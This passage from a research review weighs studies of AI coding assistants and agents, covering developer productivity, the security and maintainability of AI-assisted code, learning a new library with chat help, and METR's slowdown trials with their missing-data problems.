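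None of this measures productivity. A developer who once waited hours for a reply may now get a good answer from a chat assistant in seconds, or may lose an afternoon to a wrong one, and the forum has one fewer post in both cases. Many of the missing posts were answers rather than questions. Questions alone fell by about 10%, an estimate that narrowly misses significance at the usual 5% level. Experienced users in particular cut back on answering, perhaps because a quieter site brought them less recognition. They may have had more time to code as a result, but that doesn't mean they coded faster.

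The questions still posted on Stack Overflow could show which kinds moved to chat. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research by Gallea, who found that questions became more complex and better documented after ChatGPT's launch. This would suggest that developers took their routine questions elsewhere. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no real change in the votes that posts received. Both findings can be true, because votes reflect how useful readers find a post, not how hard the question was.

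### Detecting AI in the code itself

To make up for the missing records, Daniotti et al. (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to estimate whether a person or an AI wrote a given piece of code. They used Python functions, which are short, self-contained blocks of a program. They took the human examples from 2018, before capable AI tools existed, and added some later ones because programming styles change. To create the AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second model write new code from the description, so the two versions do the same job and differ mainly in who wrote them.

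The classifier scored 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The researchers applied it to 5 million functions from about 31 million commits, made between 2019 and 2024 by 160,097 developers (170,000 in an earlier draft). Of the developers, 100,097 were in the United States and the rest were in China, France, Germany, India and Russia. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of Python functions in the US, 23% to 24% in Germany and France, and 20% in India. The shares in China and Russia were lower. US developers who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, and the most experienced used it for 27%.

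To estimate the effect on output, Daniotti et al. compared each US developer with themselves in other quarters, after removing trends common to everyone. Going from no AI code to a 29% share was associated with 3.6% more commits per quarter. Developers also used 2.7% more new combinations of software libraries (packages of ready-made code), a sign that they were trying unfamiliar kinds of work. The gain in commits came entirely from senior developers, who made 6.2% more, while early-career developers showed no significant change despite using AI more. The researchers suggest that experienced people are quicker to understand AI code and catch its mistakes.

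The 3.6% is far below the 26% from the company trials, partly because the trials estimated the effect of using Copilot at all, whereas 3.6% is the gain at an average AI share of 29%. If the relationship stayed the same at higher shares, code written entirely by AI would be associated with about 12% more commits, which is still less than half the trials' figure. The 3.6% also covers every kind of AI tool, not just chat. The AI share jumped after the launches of Copilot, ChatGPT and the next generation of models, and the classifier cannot distinguish a line completed in the editor from one pasted from a chat. It also cannot detect a conversation that helped a developer understand a bug but contributed no code.

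Classifier mistakes distort the estimated effect of AI on output more than the estimated share of AI-written functions. If a classifier catches 95% of AI functions and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, an uncorrected share of 29% would mean a true share of about 27%. But a developer may write only a few Python functions in a quarter, so one or two mistakes can create a large false swing in that person's AI share. These false swings are unrelated to the number of commits, so they make AI look less effective than it is. Daniotti et al. found that their estimates rose substantially when they corrected for this, and they call the published figures lower bounds.

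That label is right only if measurement error is the main problem. If developers use more AI in their busiest quarters, activity bias would make the 3.6% too high, and comparing developers with themselves doesn't remove it. The abstract's claim that output "consequently" increased is therefore stronger than the design can support. The same caution applies to the paper's estimate that AI coding is worth $23 billion to $38 billion a year in the US, which is the national wage bill for coding multiplied by 3.6%. This calculation assumes that the extra commits are worth as much as the rest and that the Python results hold for other languages.

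The finding on experience is also hard to reconcile with Bonabi and colleagues, who found that only the newest users lost output when Italy blocked ChatGPT. Changes in the tools between early 2023 and the end of 2024 may explain the difference, as may the fact that Bonabi and colleagues measured the effect of losing access while the other study measured the effect of using more. But all of these GitHub studies measure experience by account age or years of activity, so a programmer who spent fifteen years on private code at a bank and joined GitHub in 2022 counts as a beginner.

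## Quality, security and understanding with completion and chat

The trials described so far timed developers or counted their output, and few checked the code itself. In the company trials of Copilot, the only measure of quality was the share of builds (automatic attempts to turn code into a running program) that succeeded. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, note that this share was significantly lower with Copilot at Accenture but did not differ across the three companies combined. Faster coding is less useful if the code lets attackers in, slows down the next developer or leaves its author unable to fix it. Other researchers have tested for these problems, with mixed results.

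### Copilot's suggestions without a human editor

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, tested the security of Copilot's code while the tool was still in preview. They wrote 89 unfinished programs, most of them based on a public list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, and asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs contained the weakness being tested. In the main set of tests, the share was 50% for C, in which programmers manage memory by hand, and 38% for Python.

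The researchers picked situations in which the obvious solution is dangerous, so the finding that two in five suggestions were unsafe doesn't apply to everyday use. For example, pasting a website visitor's input straight into a database command lets an attacker rewrite the command, which is called SQL injection. But the researchers may also have undercounted unsafe programs, because they looked for only one weakness in each and counted unclear cases as safe. No human programmers did the same tasks, so the test doesn't show whether Copilot was worse than a person.

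The surrounding code greatly affected how secure the completions were. In one database task, 6 of 25 completions were open to SQL injection. When the researchers added a safe database function elsewhere in the file, none of 18 completions were vulnerable, and when they added an unsafe one, 17 of 18 were. A language model tends to imitate the text it receives, so the same tool would probably write safer code in a careful project than in a careless one.

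### Two trials that disagree

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours to complete a set of short security-related tasks. Of these, 33 could query codex-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's Codex, in a side window and copy its answers. The other 14 worked without it, and both groups could use the web.

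The AI group gave fully secure answers less often than the control group on four of the five tasks analyzed: 21% against 43% for encrypting text, 3% against 21% for signing a message, 12% against 29% for restricting access to a folder, and 36% against 50% for adding a database entry. Results on the fifth task, formatting a number in C, were inconclusive. Yet on every task, the AI group was on average more confident than the control group that its answers were secure. Within the AI group, people who trusted the assistant more tended to give less secure answers. On the folder task, trust averaged 4.0 out of 5 among those with insecure answers and 1.5 among those with secure ones.

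The evidence is a little weaker than the abstract's claim that the AI group wrote "significantly less secure code". With all tasks pooled and adjustments for experience and security training, access to AI roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, but the 95% interval, calculated from the reported standard error, runs from a 72% reduction to a 2% increase (p = 0.056). The control group was so small that each person counts for 7 percentage points. According to the paper's text, 7% of the control group left their code open to SQL injection on the database task, compared with 36% of the AI group (p = 0.041). The paper's breakdown of results puts the control figure at 21%, in which case the difference could easily be due to chance.

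*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found little difference in security between code written with and without a completion tool. In the study, 58 students had two weeks to write eleven functions for a shopping-list program in C. Half had a Copilot-like tool that ran on code-cushman-001, a faster but less powerful Codex model. Three researchers read all the submissions together and marked the security bugs, without knowing which group each submission came from.

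The AI group averaged up to 22% fewer severe bugs per line of code. The researchers tested whether its true rate could be more than 10% above the control group's, a margin they chose. They could rule this out for functions that compiled (p = 0.04) but not quite for functions that also passed the tests (p = 0.06). *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), a study of security practices, misreports this margin as a finding of 10% more bugs.

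Counting bugs per line also favors a tool that produces longer code, and the AI group averaged 281 lines against the control group's 248. The AI group averaged 2.21 severe bugs per compiling function, slightly more than the control group's 2.09. It also submitted more compiling functions, 204 against 139, so it had more severe bugs in total, 451 against 290. The difference in completed work could be due to chance in a trial of this size. But if AI does help people write more code, the number of bugs can rise even when the rate stays the same.

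| Study | Tool | Languages | What people did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pearce and colleagues | Copilot preview, 2021 | C, Python and a hardware language | Nothing | About 40% of programs vulnerable |
| Perry and colleagues | Codex in a side window | Python, JavaScript, C | Asked for code, then copied, edited or ignored it | Fewer secure answers on four of five tasks |
| Sandoval and colleagues | Codex as inline completion | C | Accepted, edited or rejected short suggestions | Little difference in severe bugs |

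Differences between the tasks explain the two trials' disagreement better than the strength of the model does, since the more powerful model produced the worse result. Perry and colleagues mostly tested whether people knew or looked up a particular safe practice. The assistant often used libraries whose documentation warns that they are insecure, and students who searched the web were more likely to see the warning. In the shopping-list assignment, the risks came from routine memory handling, where students make many mistakes without AI. People wrote 60% of the AI group's code and 63% of its bugs, so their lines were about as likely to contain bugs as the model's.

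The choice of language has a similar effect. Copilot's suggestions were worse in C than in Python, but a trial compares working with the model to working without it, and the students' C code was no safer without the model. The C task in Perry and colleagues' trial barely tested AI code, because the assistant often produced JavaScript or Go instead and nobody copied its output directly.

In Pearce and colleagues' test, nobody could reject or repair a bad suggestion, so the 40% should overestimate how much insecure code would end up in a finished program. Light editing may not help much, though. In the shopping-list trial, suggestions that students modified made up 18% of the code and 20% of the bugs, while suggestions they kept unchanged made up 16% of each. Perry and colleagues report that 87% of secure answers needed significant edits, but they measured editing as the distance between the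 final answer and the closest AI output, so an answer that somebody wrote from scratch would also count as heavily edited.

### Security with newer models

All of these results come from Codex-era models. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023) repeated part of the 2021 test. Copilot's share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*.

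Later tests by Veracode, a company that sells software security, show much less progress. In 2025 it gave more than 100 models 80 coding tasks, and the code was insecure in 45% of cases, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) reports an average security pass rate of 56%, or a 44% failure rate. *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the newer models nonetheless write code with almost perfect syntax.

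The 56% is an average over four years of models, so one more year of results could hardly have changed it. The scores of the eleven models new in summer 2026 are better evidence. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the security tests, but six passed only 50% to 53%, below the 56% average.

Veracode has a commercial interest in the problem, and its tests differ too much from the 2021 test for the 40% and 44% figures to show a trend. In 2021, 19% of Copilot's programs were vulnerable to cross-site scripting, in which a web page shows a visitor's input in a way that lets it run as code. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) reports a failure rate of 85% for the same vulnerability. Models have almost certainly not become four times worse at avoiding this flaw, so most of the gap must come from the tests. SamHouston (2026), who announced the report on Veracode's forum, says it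 covers four languages and four kinds of vulnerability, so one very bad category can make the average much worse.

Some of the early findings clearly depended on weak models, such as Codex returning JavaScript when the user wanted C. The near-equal bug rates in the shopping-list trial also came from one small 2022 model and one group of students, and there is little reason to expect the same balance now. But the 2026 results suggest that models still often write working code that is insecure, so this wasn't just a fault of early Copilot. It is harder to tell whether the overconfidence that Perry and colleagues found depended on weak models, because tests of a model on its own don't measure how far people trust it.

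### Extending someone else's code

Borg and colleagues tested whether code written with AI is harder for the next developer to change. Their trial ran from October 2024 to January 2025, and 95% of its 151 participants were professional developers. In the first stage, participants added a feature to a small Java web application, producing 39 solutions with AI and 37 without. Those with AI mainly used Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and none handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. In the second stage, 75 other developers each extended one of these solutions, assigned at random, without AI.

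Developers who extended AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for those who extended code written without AI. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower (p = 0.56). An automated maintainability score from 1 to 10 averaged 8.49 for the AI-assisted code after the second stage and 8.44 for the rest. Automated tests covered about 70% of the lines in both groups.

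This is good evidence against a severe maintenance problem in code of this kind, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. At the slow end of the interval, developers would need about 22% more time to extend AI-assisted code. The researchers wanted 128 people in the second stage but got 75, which gave them a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. Nearly half of all participants took breaks, and many of them later estimated their own working time. Only a third of the people assigned to the second stage finished, so anyone who gave up on a badly written solution is missing from the results.

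The code also tended to deteriorate in different ways. Of the developers who extended AI-assisted solutions, 55% made an already complex block of code more complex, compared with 31% of the others. Those who extended code written without AI more often passed around long lists of simple values, another sign of poor structure (26% against 8%). In the first stage, the median number of lines added was lower with AI (123 against 166). The average was higher with AI (643 against 216), but this is misleading because four AI users added more than 2,000 lines each. The task was limited to one small feature, so the results can't show what such habits would do to a large program over several years. Borg and colleagues cite a study in which complexity rose in projects that adopted Cursor.

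The speed gain in this trial is less reliable than the maintenance result. AI users finished the first stage in a median of 30.7% less time, but the researchers had assigned AI to people who already liked using it, which could inflate the gain. The paper also cites a six-week trial of Copilot at ANZ Bank, in which participants finished Python exercises 42.3% faster and with fewer bugs. In these two trials, faster work did not come with visibly worse code.

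### Learning a new library

In Borg and colleagues' trial, the second-stage developers were new to the code, so the results don't show whether AI users understood their own work less well. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 software engineers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. One group had a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the other had only web search and documentation. Everyone had 35 minutes for two coding tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

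Anthropic, which published the trial in January 2026, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67% (p = 0.01). The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the control group's score, though news reports describe the AI group's score as 17% lower. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the control group about 25, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

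The largest gap was on questions about debugging, perhaps because the AI group had less practice at it. PPC Land reports that participants without AI ran into three errors on average, while those with AI ran into one. Some of the errors were specific to Trio and matched quiz topics, so working through them probably taught people what they needed for the quiz.

Scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Those who asked it about concepts scored 65% or higher, close to the control group's average, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%, according to InfoQ (2026). But participants chose how they used it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that the trial identifies the average effect of AI on quiz scores, while the comparison between styles is only descriptive. People who ask about concepts may already be more curious or better at Python, and splitting half of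 a 52-person trial by style leaves few people in each group.

The quiz came straight after a short session with one unfamiliar library, so it measured early learning. It does not show that experienced developers lose skills they already have, or that the AI group would have been slower a month later. Commercial bias is an unlikely explanation, since Anthropic sells coding tools and the result is unfavorable to them. The loss of understanding also does not seem to depend on a weak model, whereas the insecure suggestions of 2021 partly did. A better assistant would probably save more time than GPT-4o did here, but it would also leave users with fewer errors to learn from.

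## Agents in the editor: conflicting results in 2025

Early in 2025, developers began handing whole edits to interactive agents instead of copying code out of a chat. The first studies of these agents produced conflicting results on whether they helped. In one, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, mainly the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. In another, companies that used Cursor merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor made its agent the default. The studies overlapped in time and both involved Cursor, so differences in technology can't explain much of the gap.

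### Nineteen percent slower

Becker and colleagues, who found the 19% slowdown, work at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Their 16 developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, in mature open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The 95% interval for the slowdown is 2% to 39% more time.

The study only partly tested agents. Developers used Cursor's agent features in 55% of the tasks that allowed AI and its chat in 48%. They could also work without AI if they thought it wouldn't help, and in the recordings that the researchers checked, they did so in about one in six of these tasks.

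The recordings also give some idea of where the time went. The researchers labelled 84 hours of usable screen recordings from 74 tasks, at a resolution of about 10 seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. About 9% went to reviewing and cleaning up AI output, 4% to waiting for the model, and some to writing prompts, and they were idle more often. If those shares held for every task, a job that took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it would include about 11 minutes of reviewing and cleaning up and 5 of waiting. Those 16 minutes are less than the extra 19, and the developers presumably also saved some time on typing, so prompting, idle time and slower work elsewhere must make up the difference.

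Some of the loss came from AI output that developers didn't use. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's generations, and one developer spent at least an hour on a task with AI before discarding the changes and starting again by hand.

The developers did not notice the slowdown. Before the tasks, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. This is a good reason to distrust surveys of productivity. In one by Vella and Blincoe, 84% of engineers reported an improvement, according to Engineering Enablement's *Five studies that are changing how I think about AI*. The developers may have mistaken ease for speed, as some said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

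Bad timekeeping probably doesn't explain the slowdown. On tasks recorded on video, the slowdown was 25% measured by video length and 24% measured by the developers' own reports. A simple comparison of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts. The 19% figure corrects for this.

### Copilot users try an agent

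In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) compared an agent with Copilot rather than with no AI. In April and May 2025 they recruited 20 students who used Copilot at least once a week and had never used a coding agent. In random order, each student spent 40 minutes with Copilot's completion and chat and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an open-source agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each task involved collecting and analyzing data from the web, adding a feature to an existing project, or fixing a bug in one.

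The students solved 25% of the tasks with Copilot (5 of 20) and 60% with the agent (12 of 20; p = 0.02). The paper describes this as a 35% increase, but the success rate rose by 35 percentage points, which is more than double.

The gain in time is less clear. Among students with a correct solution, Copilot users spent an average of 25.1 minutes. Agent users spent 27.9 minutes, of which 12.5 went to reading the agent's output and writing the next instruction, and the rest to waiting while the agent ran. The agent therefore saved time only for students who did something else while it ran, and it saved them about half. The averages also cover different students and tasks, since nobody solved either of the data problems with Copilot.

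Part of the agent's advantage came from setting up projects. Students using Copilot had to install the right version of Python and the libraries each project needed, which took one student about 8 minutes, a fifth of the session. The agent did this by itself. It would not save that time for a developer who has worked on a project for five years and already has it set up.

Students also reported less mental effort with the agent, and a majority strongly agreed that it let them do things they couldn't do before. Even so, 55% said they understood Copilot's output better, and on the whole they did not want to switch. Three of the four authors list an affiliation with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, but they chose problems that existing agents had failed to solve alone, so the task selection did not obviously favor their product.

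### Cursor's change of default

Cursor released its agent in November 2024 and announced in February 2025 that the agent would be the default mode (Sacra, *Cursor Shifts to Agentic IDE*). Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago treated the change as a natural experiment. Sarkar compared organisations that had used Cursor since before the agent's release with others that did not use Cursor during the study (Schulz, 2025, *The productivity impact of coding agents*). The first group had 24 organisations and the second had 8 (Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*).

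After the change, weekly merges in the first group rose by 39% relative to the trend in the second. This figure is the difference in how much the two groups' output changed, although LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) describes it as the gap between companies that use the agent by default and those that don't. The share of merges that teams later reverted did not change significantly over the next six months, nor did the average number of lines or files per merged pull request. The rate of bug fixes fell slightly.

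The design's one strength is that Cursor chose the date, so companies could not have timed the switch to coincide with a busy period. But they had already chosen to use Cursor, and firms that adopt new tools early may also be growing faster. With eight comparison organisations, a few unusual months at one or two could shift the result substantially. Anthropic also released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same month as the change of default, so the estimate may partly reflect the effect of a better model.

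The size of the effect is also a little suspicious. Cursor reported that in March 2025 about 2.5 times as many people used Tab, its inline completion, as used its agent, so at most 40% of its users were using the agent. If the 24 organisations were typical and all their developers merged at the same rate, the agent's users would have had to roughly double their output to raise the total by 39%. The required increase was smaller later in the year, as more people took up the agent, but it would be larger if some developers at these companies didn't use Cursor at all. A doubling is possible, but the default alone is unlikely to explain it.

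Sarkar's data on who benefited come from a much larger group, 86,665 developers in 1,000 organisations. Having 6.6 more years of work experience was associated with a 6% higher rate of accepting the agent's code. With Tab, by contrast, junior developers accepted more. Experienced developers were also more likely to ask the agent for a plan before asking for code, and people who planned first accepted more of the result. Schulz, Cursor's president, suggests that experienced developers may give agents better instructions, judge the code with more confidence, or have more clearly scoped tasks.

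However, a higher acceptance rate does not mean a larger gain in output. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership reports that designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers, and designers are unlikely to be better judges of code. The results on experience therefore don't contradict the slowdown among veteran open-source developers.

### Heavy and light weeks at Microsoft

*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) provides a second company estimate, though it does not isolate agents. The study followed 16,223 engineers in Microsoft's cloud and AI organisation from February to December 2025 and counted each engineer's weekly Copilot interactions (suggestions, prompts and acceptances). The count combines all Copilot activity in the editor and excludes its command-line tool. An engineer could probably reach the top category, 165 or more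 interactions a week, with inline completion alone.

The researchers compared each engineer with themselves in other weeks, using the model

$$\ln E[\text{PRs}_{it}] = \beta_1 \text{Coding}_{it} + \beta_2 \text{Browser}_{it} + \gamma_1 \text{Low}_{it} + \gamma_2 \text{Moderate}_{it} + \gamma_3 \text{High}_{it} + \alpha_i + \delta_t$$

Here PRs is the number of pull requests that engineer *i* opened in week *t* and completed within 28 days. Coding and Browser are hours spent in code editors and web browsers, α is a constant for each engineer, and δ is a constant for each week. Each γ measures the difference from a week without Copilot. The estimate of γ<sub>3</sub> is 0.340, and e<sup>0.340</sup> is 1.405. Engineers therefore completed 40.5% more pull requests in their heaviest Copilot weeks than in weeks without it, for the same editor and browser hours. The gain was 21% in light weeks and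 39% in moderate ones, so it barely rose between moderate and heavy use.

The 40.5% already includes most of the time that Copilot saves, because an engineer who finishes each pull request sooner will complete more of them in the same hours. Holding hours constant therefore hides less of the saving than Heilman and colleagues claim when they call the figure conservative.

The bigger worry is activity bias, since engineers may use Copilot most in their best weeks. Two checks count against simple versions of this. Using Microsoft's AI in programs such as Word and Teams predicted almost no change in pull requests, so the result doesn't just reflect weeks of general enthusiasm for AI. An engineer's Copilot use also predicted little change in teammates' output, which a shared deadline would have raised too.

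A third check, which found that engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' code in weeks of heavy Copilot use, is less reassuring. Heilman and colleagues take this as evidence that people were not simply writing more code and reviewing less. But the same pattern would appear if some weeks are more productive anyway, perhaps because the engineer had fewer interruptions, and people use Copilot more in those weeks. Total coding hours would not capture this difference, because they don't record whether the hours came in long blocks or in short gaps between meetings.

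### Which explanations hold up

| Study | People | Comparison | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 open-source developers | Any AI against none | Time on tasks fixed in advance | 19% more time |
| Chen and colleagues | 20 students | Agent against Copilot | Correct solutions in 40 minutes | 60% against 25% |
| Sarkar | 24 organisations with Cursor, 8 without | Before and after the agent became the default | Merged pull requests | 39% more |
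| Heilman and colleagues | 16,223 Microsoft engineers | Heavy Copilot weeks against weeks without it | Pull requests for the same hours | 40.5% more |

The student trial doesn't strictly conflict with the slowdown, because the trial had no condition without AI. An agent could be better than Copilot even if developers who know the project are faster without either. The slowdown does conflict with the two company estimates.

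The difference between measuring time and measuring volume does not easily reconcile the two results. A developer who needs 19% more time for each task would have to work about 65% more hours to finish 39% more tasks of the same size (1.19 × 1.39 = 1.65). Working on several tasks at once while agents run could close some of that gap. At Microsoft, however, the gain appeared with hours held constant, which implies that developers worked about 1.4 times as fast as they would have without the tools, compared with 0.84 times as fast in the open-source trial.

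The number of pull requests could still overstate the gain if AI made each one worth less. Developers probably weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the size of pull requests didn't change significantly in Sarkar's data, and the Microsoft gain was largest, at 70%, for pull requests that touched seven or more files. But agents can also inflate the size of a pull request. One of the students complained to OpenHands that it had created ten files with more than 1,000 lines each. With AI, developers in the open-source trial wrote 47% more lines per hour of expected work, although this could be chance (p = 0.16). So a pull request that touches many files is not necessarily a bigger piece of work. None of the four studies measured both the time for a fixed task and the number of pull requests.

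Lack of practice is the most directly tested explanation for the slowdown, and it has little support. Only 44% of Becker and colleagues' developers had used Cursor before, but AI slowed them down about as much as it slowed the newcomers. Excluding each developer's first tasks with AI, up to eight of them, made little difference. The paper originally showed a speedup of about 25% for the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, which supporters of the tools could reasonably have taken as a sign that skill comes late. A second developer later corrected their reported experience to more than 100 hours. That developer was slower with AI, and including their tasks brings the estimate for experienced users to roughly zero. Two developers are too few to show what happens after hundreds of hours, but a few weeks of practice would probably not have reversed the result.

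Familiarity with the code explains the slowdown better. In the second half of the trial, developers rated each task in advance for how much similar work they had done and how much they would need to look up. AI slowed them more on tasks they knew well and on tasks they could do from memory. The researchers call this moderate evidence, and it rests on small subgroups, but it fits what the developers said. One who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as a commit) thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another doubted that an agent could ever beat the maintainer of a specialized part of the code.

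Familiarity could easily explain why students gained from an agent in projects they had never seen. It is a less convincing explanation for the company results, because engineers there also work mostly on their own employer's code. They may know that code less well than developers who averaged 1,500 commits to one project know theirs, but neither company study measured familiarity.

The open-source projects also had unusually strict standards. All the developers said they had to modify AI code, and 75% said they read every line of it. In early tests on some of the same projects, agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a task right but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. Such code could pass as correct in the student trial and still need an hour's work before an open-source maintainer would accept it. The company data can't show whether engineers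 there accepted lower quality, because reverts include only the changes that someone undoes. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) found that open-source projects adopting Cursor had a large but temporary rise in speed and a lasting rise in complexity and code warnings, which is at least consistent with a hidden loss of quality. But every project in the slowdown trial had high standards, so the trial can't separate the effect of those standards from the effects of project size or the developers' familiarity with the code.

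The choice of tasks seems the most important of the remaining untested explanations. The open-source developers worked from a fixed list, with anything longer than two hours broken up where possible. Engineers at a company can give AI the work that suits it, and take on tedious jobs they would otherwise have left undone. One of the open-source developers described doing this within a task, making small changes that wouldn't have been worth the trouble by hand. These extra jobs add to a company's count of pull requests and may well be useful, but they don't speed up the original work.

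Being able to choose when to use AI can't fully explain the conflicting results, though, because the open-source developers could also choose not to use it. If they had known which tasks AI would slow down, its average effect should have been no worse than zero, but their forecasts show that they didn't know. Company engineers may be no better at predicting this, in which case some of their gain must come from doing different work or from using Copilot in weeks when they were already more productive.

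To separate these possibilities, researchers would need a trial that randomises access to AI for weeks at a time and lets developers choose their work, but it would be hard to find a control group. METR (2026) considers the results of its second experiment unreliable, partly because more developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. It still thinks the tools were probably speeding developers up more by early 2026.

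## The repeat trial of late 2025 and the loss of its control group

METR began a second trial in August 2025 to see whether newer tools had changed the slowdown it had measured that spring. By then, open-source developers were adopting agents such as Claude Code and Codex. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in February 2026 and gave reasons for distrusting them.

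The design was much the same as in the first trial, with METR randomly deciding for each task whether the developer could use AI. The data cover 57 developers with a median of ten years' experience, 143 repositories (project code stores) and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. The 47 new recruits worked on a wider mix of projects, including smaller and younger ones. METR cut pay from $150 an hour to $50.

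### Shorter task times, wide intervals

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

METR describes the results as a "speedup" of −18% and −4%, where the minus sign means that tasks took less time. This is easy to misread, and some retellings report the update as confirming the slowdown. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) warns of the opposite error, in posts that present the update as proof of an 18% productivity boost. That figure comes from only ten people, and its interval includes zero.

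The evidence for a change since the first trial is stronger than the evidence for either new result by itself. If these are 95% intervals and the estimates are independent, a gap as large as the one between +19% and −18% would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. But this compares the ten developers who returned with all 16 from the first trial, and the six who did not return may have been different.

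### Missing developers and missing tasks

The trial needed developers who would do about half their work without AI, and METR had trouble finding and keeping them. One developer from the first trial was "torn" about returning, because they wanted to help but liked using AI. Those who refused were probably the ones who expected the most from the tools, so the trial underrepresents them.

The pay cut may also have contributed to the refusals, since a developer who would put up with slow, tedious work for $150 an hour might not for $50. METR's interviews and surveys suggest that higher expectations of AI were the main reason, but the trial changed the pay and the tools at the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

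Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. AI cuts eight of them to 9 hours and the other two to 4 hours, so the full list takes 80 hours instead of 100, a saving of 20%. If the developer keeps the two tasks with the largest savings out of the trial, the remaining eight take 72 hours instead of 80, and the measured saving is 10%, half the true one. The coin flip can't fix this because it applies only to the tasks the developer submits, and recruiting more developers who behave the same way wouldn't fix it either.

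The trial also lost tasks after they were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If developers gave up on the longest no-AI tasks, the remaining ones would be too short on average to be a fair comparison, and the trial would understate how much AI helps.

The recorded hours also became less reliable. Developers often switched to an unrelated task while an agent worked, and they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Suppose a developer spends a four-hour afternoon running three agents on three tasks that would each take three hours by hand. If they record four hours for each task, each appears to take 33% longer with AI, although they finished nine hours' work in four. If they divide the afternoon equally between the tasks, each takes 1 hour 20 minutes, and AI appears to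 more than double their speed.

METR concludes that the true gain is probably larger than its estimate. This seems right, but the true gain could still be smaller. Some developers said the quality of their finished work, such as the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they had AI. If they did less thorough work with it, part of the measured time saving came from doing less work.

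### Whether developers know where AI helps

METR's argument also assumes that the tasks developers withheld would have gained more from AI. In the first trial, developers expected AI to save them time but it slowed them down, so their expectations are somewhat suspect. But they could be wrong about the average gain and still know which tasks gain most.

An outside analyst, TFD (2026), tested this with the trial's public data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. TFD compared task times with and without AI, adjusting for how long developers had expected each task to take without it. AI cut task time by 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest.

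The difference supports METR's argument, but only weakly. TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference, and did not try to quantify the uncertainty. Only a task that takes more than an hour by hand can meet the threshold, so the result may partly reflect task length rather than developers' skill at predicting.

TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer, using a model that allows individuals to differ around a common average. The average cut in time was 7% and the largest was 25%. The 25% figure is probably due in part to chance, because it is the largest of 57 noisy estimates.

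To estimate how the missing data might affect the result, TFD then assumed that half the developers and half the tasks were missing, and that these resembled the ones with the biggest gains in the sample. On those assumptions, AI would cut time by about 20%, making work about 1.25 times as fast. TFD presents this as a rough test that leans high, not as a best guess.

Half is a high estimate, since METR thinks selection affected a minority of developers and tasks. But the assumed gains may be too small. A job that falls from 20 hours to 2 takes 90% less time, a much larger saving than any TFD assumed. If such jobs made up a fifth of developers' no-AI hours and the rest took 6% less time, the overall saving would be about 23%. Nobody can check the one-fifth figure with this dataset, because those jobs are missing from it.

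### Which tasks the gain applies to

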